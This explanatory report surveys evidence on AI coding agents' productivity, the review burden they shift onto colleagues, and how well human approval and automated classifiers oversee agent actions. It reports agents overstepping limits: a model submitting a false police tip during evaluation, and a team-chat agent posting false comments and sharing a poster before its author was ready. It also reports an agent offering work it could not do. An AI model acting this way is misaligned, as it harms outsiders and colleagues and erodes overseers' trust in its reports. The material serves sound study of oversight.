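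Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps do not reach a meaningful number of users. But the number of new apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Usage may also be flat because people have limited time for apps, however good the new ones are.

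A similar change has happened in book publishing. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Unlike the additional apps, the additional books seem to have benefited readers, because the benefits from many titles with small audiences added up.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

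GitHub's records show how much people produced but not how long they worked. Becker and colleagues measured time in a randomized trial, though the result is dated because it used the tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by encouraging them to do additional or smaller tasks.

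Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output instead, and were idle somewhat more often. Waiting, reviewing and cleaning up took about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task. Without that work and waiting, the task would still have taken 104 minutes, so prompting, idle time or slower work elsewhere must have contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and starting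 again by hand.

This comes close to directly measuring the loss from working with an AI, since the developers did worse with it than alone. They were free to avoid the loss by not using the AI, but they didn't notice it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Saving effort may also have mattered to them, since 69% kept using the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, after the study.

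Developers overestimated how much AI helped them, but they had some idea of where it was most useful. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. This partial knowledge caused a problem in the next trial.

### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results with those of the first trial. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

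| Trial | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result shows that AI saved time. METR still thinks developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, and that the trial missed much of the gain.

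Developers who expected the most from AI often stayed away, because taking part meant doing half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

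Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Running several agents at once also makes it unclear how long a task takes. Suppose a developer who could fix a bug by hand in 60 minutes instead spends ten minutes briefing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends ten minutes reviewing the result. The task takes 70 minutes from start to finish, 17% longer than by hand, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 67% less. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

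If developers reported something close to the elapsed time, the trial made agents look slower than they were. Counting only the time developers spent attending to a task can introduce the opposite error. Switching between tasks may slow down the other task, and if AI is forbidden on that one, the delay makes working without AI look slower than it is. METR thinks the timing problem is less serious than the missing people and tasks. It has since considered shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

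### Time saved according to agents' logs

Transcripts of coding agent sessions offer an easier way to estimate time saved, without asking anyone to give up AI. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. Dividing this estimate by the time people actually spent gave savings factors between about 1.5 and 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 agents at once, not counting the helpers those agents started, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

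These logs capture the parallel work that the trial handled badly, but they miss some of the time people spend on it. METR counted each ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing adds nothing to the total, even though a fast agent creates this kind of review work. The total also excludes the time colleagues spend checking the work later. The model's estimates of how long the work would take unaided are rough too. In 34 comparisons with human estimates, they were typically off by a factor of two to three and usually too high.

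Even a perfect estimate of time saved would overstate productivity, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Before AI, the engineer completes four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, the same work takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.

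Suppose the engineer keeps dividing the day equally and produces four documents and four pull requests. This would have taken 24 hours by hand, so by this measure AI has tripled the engineer's speed. But the engineer would never have written four pull requests a day at five hours each, and the additional ones are probably worth less than the first. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, that value rises by a factor of 2.24. More generally, the gain in value lies between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do with it, provided that they choose their tasks well and know how much time AI saves.

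Transcripts contain only the new tasks that people gave to an agent, so they tend to produce the highest figure. METR calls low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the time the whole sample would have taken by hand.

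People seem to notice this difference when asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. The same people's median estimates were that their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

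Estimates from merged pull requests avoid one weakness of transcripts, because somebody has at least accepted the work. Epoch AI, a research group, had three language models estimate how long the pull requests of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken one engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced output estimated at more than 24 hours of work. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that was only two days out of 101. The highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

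### How much of the gap is coordination loss

On GitHub, individual output has grown much faster than finished software. The gap can't all be attributed to process loss, because 180% more commits would mean 180% more potential productivity only if the additional commits were as useful as the earlier ones and users wanted that much more software. Coordination loss may contribute to the gap, for example when finished code waits for an overloaded reviewer. But fixed release dates, unwanted apps and wordy code could produce the same gap even in a perfectly coordinated team.

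Comparing projects with different numbers of people would help separate these causes. A developer who maintains a project alone does not wait for a colleague's approval. If commits outpace releases by as much in solo projects as in large teams, coordination between people is probably not the main reason. Solo developers still have to brief the agent and check its work, so researchers would also need to record how long that takes. In large teams, researchers could measure how long each pull request waits for its first review to see whether reviewers are falling behind.

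Better agents alone may not close the gap. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that most field experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. These experiments can show that a tool is useful, but not whether replacing it with a more capable one leads to more finished work. To test this, a company could give half of its developers the new model a few months before the others and compare what each group delivers to customers.

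## Review work and workplace accounts: who bears the cost

When a developer hands a task to an agent, a colleague often has to check the result. Suppose a change takes the developer 60 minutes to write by hand and the colleague 20 minutes to review. With an agent, the developer spends five minutes on a brief and passes the code on unread. The colleague now needs 40 minutes, because the developer can't explain the code. Together they save 35 minutes, but the developer spends 55 minutes less and the colleague 20 minutes more. If the developer then sends four such changes a day instead of one, the colleague's daily review time rises from 20 minutes to 160. The extra changes may be worth that time, but the developer decides to send them and the colleague has to review them.

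The GitHub figures show smaller gains in releases than in commits, but they don't measure review work. Review comments, surveys and interviews give a rough idea of how much of it there is.

### From request to merge

An agent-written change starts with a request, for example to fix a bug. The agent edits its own copy of the code, runs tests and opens a pull request with a description. A reviewer then has to work out what the request was for, whether the code does it and what else it might break.

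*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a 16-message exchange between a reviewer and an AI agent on the open-source project Agoric. The reviewer asked the agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do so. When the reviewer later asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it could not create one. The reviewer complained that the agent should have made this clear "before you offer to do something that you cannot do". The exchange about the offer added only communication overhead, which fell on the reviewer. The published extract doesn't show whether the change was merged.

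A change can create more work even after it is approved. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) recalled an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem. The team noticed only after the merge that the fix would have broken the way people view mail 99% of the time.

### Longer conversations but faster merges

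Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. More than half began with an agent reviewing a person's code, and only 6,519 began with a person reviewing an agent's.

Conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments. The difference is about 0.2 comments, or one more comment in every five conversations. The count doesn't measure how long the reviewer spent reading.

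The paper also reports that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a change, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. The second figure counts changes only in conversations that ended after the first round of human comments, and two thirds continued past that round. About half of those that ended there led to a change (17.5/33.6 = 52%), so the figures don't show that agents ignore feedback more often than people do.

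Many agent-written changes involve no discussion. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent-written pull requests from a 2025 dataset and found that 28.3% merged within a minute. About 98% of those quick merges came from OpenAI's Codex. A minute is too short for a review, so either somebody had read the code before the pull request opened or nobody read it before it merged.

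At the other extreme, some pull requests received human feedback and then no further work. Dao and colleagues call a pull request abandoned if the project rejected it and no new commit followed within 14 days of the feedback. By this definition, about 90 of 2,364 pull requests (3.8%) were abandoned. The paper's 10% figure is for Codex alone. Dao and colleagues blame the agents, but the people who had set them to work may have lost interest, and in either case nobody used the feedback a reviewer had written.

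In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merge several times faster than human-written ones and attract fewer comments, even per changed line. This is compatible with the longer conversations Zhong's team found, because that team looked only at changes that somebody had commented on. If reviewers comment on half as many agent-written changes but each conversation is 11.8% longer, total discussion still falls by 44%.

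Agents' changes might merge faster because they are simpler. In the 2025 dataset, the agent-written pull requests that merged instantly were smaller than the other agent-written ones (a median of 68 changes compared with 104) and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% compared with 18.4%). This comparison covers only agents' pull requests, and studies that compare agents with people disagree about whose changes are larger.

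There is better evidence that fewer people check agents' work. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. If agents' changes still merge faster, a complete lack of review is no longer a likely reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

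A third possibility is that developers settle most problems with the agent before review, leaving little to discuss. None of these studies measured that preparation. They also cover only public projects, where a reviewer may never have met the person submitting the change. In a firm, the reviewer can usually ask that person face to face.

### Predicting which reviews will be costly

Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests would be among the fifth with the most reviews and comments. It uses information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of changed lines and files, the file types, the length of the description and whether it includes a plan. With accurate predictions, a project could ask for improvements before anyone started reading the changes.

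When tested on later data, the model ranked a high-effort pull request above an ordinary one 96% of the time, compared with 93% for ranking by size alone. On projects that were not in its training data, the figures dropped to 83% and 65%, so the information other than size matters most there.

Flagging the 20% of pull requests that the model scored highest caught 69% of the demanding ones. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests are demanding, this means catching 138, missing 62 and flagging 62 ordinary ones. The model is much less useful for changes of fewer than 51 lines, where only 3.5% of flagged pull requests turned out to be demanding.

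The model predicts the number of comments, which is a poor measure of review time. A reviewer who reads for an hour and approves without comment adds almost nothing to the count. The prediction also doesn't account for a change's value, and a large change that takes 30 comments may be the most useful of the month. Dao and colleagues recommend quickly rejecting complex changes that lack a plan. Asking for the plan first would be safer, but an agent can write one in seconds, so the requirement may soon stop separating careful authors from careless ones.

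### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The table shows the percentage of respondents who reported each change in their reviews compared with before AI-assisted coding. The rest saw no change.

| | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56 | 22 |
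| Changes that are too large | 60 | 13 |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47 | 19 |
| Authors who can't explain a change | 49 | 26 |
| Missing evidence of testing | 34 | 34 |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20 | 47 |
| Authors whose revisions don't address comments | 24 | 31 |

Pull request descriptions have improved, but authors seem to understand their own changes less well. This fits the idea that agents prepare the written material well, while authors are less prepared to answer questions about it. One interviewee described reviewing as coaching someone else's AI, with "zero responsibility on the authors".

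Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and ignored comments, but survey respondents said these problems had become less common. The researchers had chosen most interviewees for reviewing unusually many changes, so the interviews probably show the heaviest burdens. Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey provided usable answers, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

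A survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 77.8% of respondents have had more pull requests to review since agent-written ones became common. They use "reviewability debt" to mean the explanation, testing and ownership that an author leaves out and a reviewer has to supply.

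Respondents also said they were stricter with AI. If a reorganization of code passed its tests and supposedly left the code's behavior unchanged, 52.3% said they would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, and 19.7% said the same for an AI. The question about AI always came second, which may have encouraged people to give a different answer. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same survey, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. It cites an experiment in which 385 developers judged code labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on what they accepted, but greater complexity made them accept more faulty code, so reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say.

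### Returning work to the author

When Newman and colleagues asked which strategies helped most, the most common answer, chosen by 27% of respondents, was having authors check their own changes before submitting them. Another 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% said they wait for automated tests to pass before reviewing an AI-written change, and 41.8% said they want evidence that a known person will maintain the code.

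These rules can help even if they save no time in total. Suppose the developer in the opening example spends an extra 15 minutes checking and explaining the agent's code, which shortens the review from 40 minutes to 25. The total is still 45 minutes, but each change now takes the developer 20 minutes instead of five, so the developer has a reason not to send changes that aren't worth that time.

Companies can also give the first review to another agent. In Newman's survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviews, and most of those asked said it made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. There is no sign that it solved their problem.

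AI reviewers also give developers more to read. In the public projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from people. Agents made far more suggestions, so the adopted totals were similar, at roughly 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Developers left about 73,000 agent suggestions unused, compared with 11,000 from people. In a sample of unused agent suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% were wrong.

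### A bottleneck or a responsibility

Some companies want to remove human review because they think it prevents them from benefiting from faster coding. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, whose instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In contrast, the security organization OWASP and the Debian software project require a human to review every change because a person must take responsibility for it.

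Review also teaches people about the code and about each other's work. One interviewee called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was therefore reluctant to automate it. The survey found no clear decline in this benefit, as 43% said review had become less valuable for understanding the code and 38% disagreed. The loss of mentoring is clearer. Reviewers aren't teaching anyone when their comments go straight to an agent, and 62% said reviews feel less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed.

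Mandatory review offers little protection if reviewers have no time to read the changes. In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews now focus more on high-level questions such as design and intent, which is one way to use limited time. That focus makes sense if tests or agents reliably catch the smaller errors, but a change can solve its stated problem and still do damage elsewhere, as the mail program shows.

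A compromise is to require human approval only for risky changes. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to code 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then built a theory of how AI affects review. They predict that this rule shortens waiting times, while requiring approval for every change lengthens them. They based the theory on what practitioners argue in public and have not tested it.

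### An agent in the team chat

Agents can also create work for colleagues outside programming, even when nobody has given them a task. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which a large technology company added to the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. It could act without being asked, for example by scheduling meetings, filing bug reports or commenting on documents. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

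Some of its contributions were valuable. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which the technical lead then approved. It also found a bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. Several people used it for administrative work and summaries.

However, it mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions and left comments about them. Developers stopped work to look at the notifications, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bug reports and turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also shared a link to a poster before its author was ready to show it. Some people moved sensitive conversations to private chats, which made the shared chat less useful to the rest of the team.

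A false comment takes the agent seconds to write, but if it interrupts 12 people for five minutes each, the team loses an hour. An employee who kept posting such comments would hear complaints and probably stop. To stop an agent, somebody has to notice the pattern and know which setting to change, and one participant couldn't tell where the agent had stored an instruction to respond less.

The study can't show whether the benefits outweighed the interruptions, because it didn't measure the teams' output. The agent's developers co-wrote the study, but the interviewers had not built the agent, and the developers saw only findings and anonymous quotations.

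### Do people ask colleagues for help less?

The Procter & Gamble experiment suggested that AI can do part of what a colleague otherwise would, which would give people less reason to ask each other for help. When an agent answers a question correctly, it spares a colleague an interruption, but the colleague also doesn't learn that somebody is stuck.

One participant in the Team Agent study said that when the agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed silent, even though the agent wasn't helping. Qadri and colleagues report this as a "bystander effect", but it is one person's account.

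The decline in mentoring suggests something similar, and half of the respondents in Newman's survey said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code (28% disagreed). But these answers concern feedback on finished work, and neither study counted how often people asked for help. A company could give an agent to randomly chosen teams first, then compare them with the other teams on how many questions people ask and how many a colleague answers.

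### One scientist and several agents

At an X-ray facility in the United States, the scientist who instructed the AI agents also checked their work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments there that mapped how nanoparticles pack together in thin films. The experiments took more than 50 hours of active work. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to other agents, which controlled the instrument, analyzed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results.

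Setting up a basic experiment of this kind had previously taken about six hours, and such work typically needed three experts. With the agents, one scientist needed about two hours. The two hours don't include the time spent building the system and preparing the agents' instructions, and no control group of human experts did the same experiments.

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text that the team exchanged but made about a third of the decisions on proposed ideas. The scientist also caught some errors that the agents had missed. In the third experiment, the lead agent confirmed that measurements could be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the code. The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

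Errors that the scientist caught in the agents' work made up 8% to 18% of all corrections, depending on the experiment. An AI model compiled these figures from the team's messages, and human checkers confirmed 62% to 86% of the sequences of events they sampled. The figures exclude errors that nobody noticed. A different scientist might also have caught more or fewer errors. Luthra and colleagues built the system they evaluated.

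## Keeping humans involved as agents become more capable

A person can improve an agent's work, for example by correcting an error or supplying a fact the agent lacks. A person can also provide assurance that somebody competent has checked the work, authority for a decision, and accountability if it goes wrong. A good result doesn't provide these by itself, so they can justify a team that produces less than the agent would alone.

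A person can have authority over a decision without having expertise in it. A patient knows less than the surgeon and won't improve the surgical plan, but the decision whether to have the operation still belongs to the patient, however good the surgeon or machine becomes. Assurance is more fragile than authority because it requires skill, and approval from someone who couldn't have recognized a mistake isn't evidence that there was none.

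### When correction turns into interference

A person who reviews an agent's answers can correct wrong ones, but can also spoil right ones. Suppose the agent is right with probability p, and the person corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share r of its right ones. The person then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)c − pr,

which is positive only if p is below c/(c + r). As the agent improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

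*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides rough values for c and r, though the model it tested, GPT-3.5, is now very old. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each, about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so c was 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they got about 103 of the other 576 wrong, so r was about 18%. At these rates, people improve on a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time.

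Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They probably did so by answering the questions they already knew and leaving the rest to the model. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know, but it should last longer for information a model cannot look up, such as what a client said on the phone yesterday. Someone who overrides the agent only on such matters changes few right answers to wrong ones and can stay useful even when the agent is very good.

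### A rapidly rising solo baseline

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, according to judges. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21%.

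An agent's success rate affects which jobs are worth delegating. A simple rule is that the success rate has to exceed the time spent on briefing and review divided by the time the job takes by hand. For a ten-hour project, a success rate of 2.5% justifies only 15 minutes of briefing and review, while 41.3% justifies about four hours.

The best agent still falls short of the professional in about 59 of 100 projects. People have to finish or redo those projects unless the client is satisfied with weaker work. They also have to find out what the client wants and decide whether to accept the result. The index starts from a finished brief, so it doesn't measure how well agents would find out what the client wants.

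A higher average doesn't show which projects will fail. Two agents could both succeed 41% of the time, but one fails on every animation and succeeds on every spreadsheet, so a manager can send the animations to a person and do little checking of the spreadsheets. The other fails unpredictably on both, so somebody has to check everything. A new version with a higher average can also fail on a project that the old one completed. People therefore can't withdraw from 41% of the work when the index reaches 41%.

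### Will competition remove human checks?

If checks slow work down, companies that drop them can deliver sooner and charge less. Customers often can't see whether anybody checked the work, so they may not pay extra for it. Careful companies then lose business until they drop their checks too, and this can happen even if nobody thinks the checks are useless.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

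A bottleneck isn't always worth removing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so waiting is weak evidence that a human check isn't worth the delay.

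A rare disaster can waste more time than skipping human checks saves. This is a good reason for society to keep checks, but companies that keep them may still lose out to competitors. Suppose a ten-minute check would prevent a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks and wastes 200,000 minutes. The check saves an average of 20 minutes per task, twice the time it takes. But if companies each do 1,000 tasks a year without the check, about nine in ten will avoid a disaster that year, save 10,000 minutes, and look better run than rivals that kept the check.

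Liability is supposed to correct this by making the company pay for the harm. It works poorly if the harm exceeds what the company owns, or if nobody traces it back to the agent. Tracing can be slow. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

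The tip did little damage because the police had marked it as spam, so the check that worked came from people who had not agreed to take part. An agent that sent one such message a day would have sent about 60 before anyone noticed. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat without requiring closer monitoring.

Legal duties of human oversight deal with competition more directly because they apply to every rival. The European Union's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in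 a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Most coding and office work falls outside these rules, and a company can comply on paper by having someone approve a system's output without reviewing it.

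The last reply is that people need to keep doing some of the work to stay able to step in. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described how automation takes over the routine cases and leaves people the rare, difficult ones, for which they no longer have enough practice. Emami and colleagues worry most about junior scientists, and cite a 2026 study in which people who depended on coding assistants understood the underlying concepts less well. Practice reduces output today and is useful only in an emergency, by which time the employee may have moved to a competitor. Companies are therefore likely to provide too little of it unless a regulator requires it, as with airline pilots.

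Competition seems likely to lead companies to drop human checks on routine work where failures do little damage or harm outsiders instead of the company. Checks are much more likely to survive where the company would bear a large loss itself, or where the same requirement is enforced on all its competitors.

### Five ways to involve a person

Companies also have a choice between kinds of involvement, which differ in how much attention they take and in how they fail.

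| Arrangement | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | Whether each action may go ahead | Attention fades |
| Approving selected actions | Whether the riskiest actions may go ahead | Somebody has to predict which actions are risky |
| Answering when the agent asks | Whatever the agent is unsure about | The agent may not realize that it should ask |
| Setting goals and checking results | What to make and whether to accept it | Harm along the way can go unnoticed |
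| Serving as a specialist for the agent | The part that the agent hands over | The agent controls what the person sees |

A team can combine them, for example by letting an agent work freely towards a goal but requiring approval before it deletes customer data.

### Approving every command

The best data on step-by-step approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), was 93%. Users began a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.

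A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

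An automated check, in which a separate model classifies each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused 137 of those 937 commands (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that the automated check allowed (5%). If a refusal from either had been enough to block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (90%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone. Adding a tired reviewer to a good automated check therefore gave much less protection than two independent checks would.

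The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. The 89% also ignores false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic ran the comparison to justify a change to its own product. Even with these limitations, the gap between 14% and 89% is so large that step-by-step approval does not look like a good safeguard.

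Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had more harm overall. If the system flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 automated ones, for example, the manual sessions would have had slightly less serious harm overall (0.63 cases per 1,000 compared with 0.72).

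The automated mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Business users who adopted the mode open about 25% more pull requests, though they may already have been busier. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which means approving selected actions.

### Stepping in at selected points

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements for a team of agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. In the targeted mode, called CoPilot, humans give guidance at six points, including the choice of hypothesis, the design of the experiment and the draft. Other modes pause either at three checkpoints, between phases, or at every stage. The team worked on the same ten topics in each mode, and a paper that scored at least 5 out of 10 counted as accepted.

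| Mode | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human input | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Six targeted points | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |
| Before the experiment only | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiment only | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |

The paper reports acceptance rates of 87.5% for targeted guidance, 50% for approval at every stage and 25% for no input. These rates leave out topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, the three modes produced seven, five and two accepted papers, so targeted guidance beat approval at every stage by only two papers. The average scores also leave out the missing papers. If each one counts as a 1, the lowest possible score, the targeted mode's average drops from 7.27 to 6.02, and its lead over approval at every stage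 shrinks from about 2.1 points to 0.8.

It is unclear why approval at every stage did worse. Each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so approval at every stage should have received everything the targeted mode did, plus approvals that contained no advice. Liu and colleagues think these empty approvals added noise, but with ten topics the difference could also be chance. The paper also reports the number of interventions inconsistently. Its table lists six for the targeted mode and 23 for approval at every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29.

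*Agon* (2026) notes that the interventions were scripted and entered at fixed stages, so the experiment can show where good advice helps, but not whether a real scientist would still give good advice at the twentieth stage. Evidence from the Claude Code testers suggests that approval at every stage would have had worse results with real people.

One example of help that mattered comes from a topic where the agents were supposed to compare ways of testing a statistical model. Without guidance, all eight methods produced identical results, and an automatic check accepted the figures because they matched the experiment's logs. In the targeted mode, the agents were told to check whether the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison.

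More computing can replace some of this help by making the agents more reliable. In a separate test without human input, the researchers ran each topic three times and kept the best paper. The agents then produced a paper on all ten topics, with an average score of 5.62, but only three papers were accepted, compared with seven in the targeted mode.

*PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a similar system, suggests that human guidance helps mainly by rescuing failing runs. Papers written with and without guidance both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. The papers covered different topics, so the equal scores are only rough evidence. If the pattern holds up, people should spend their time on runs that are going wrong, provided they can recognize them in time.

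### Answering the agent's questions

Agents could ask for help when they need it, so that people don't have to look for problems themselves. Emami and colleagues tested this with an agent based on GPT-5-mini on ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a written report. The agent scored 0.39 when it had no way to ask questions. When it was given a tool for asking and encouraged to use it, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

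Every question the agent asked received the same kind of automatic reply instead of a human answer. The reply told the agent to continue and contained no information. The drop from 0.39 to 0.24 therefore reflects the effect of interrupting the work and does not measure the value of human advice. In about 71% of the forced questions, the agent asked for an assessment of work it had done, which is where a real expert's answer might have helped most.

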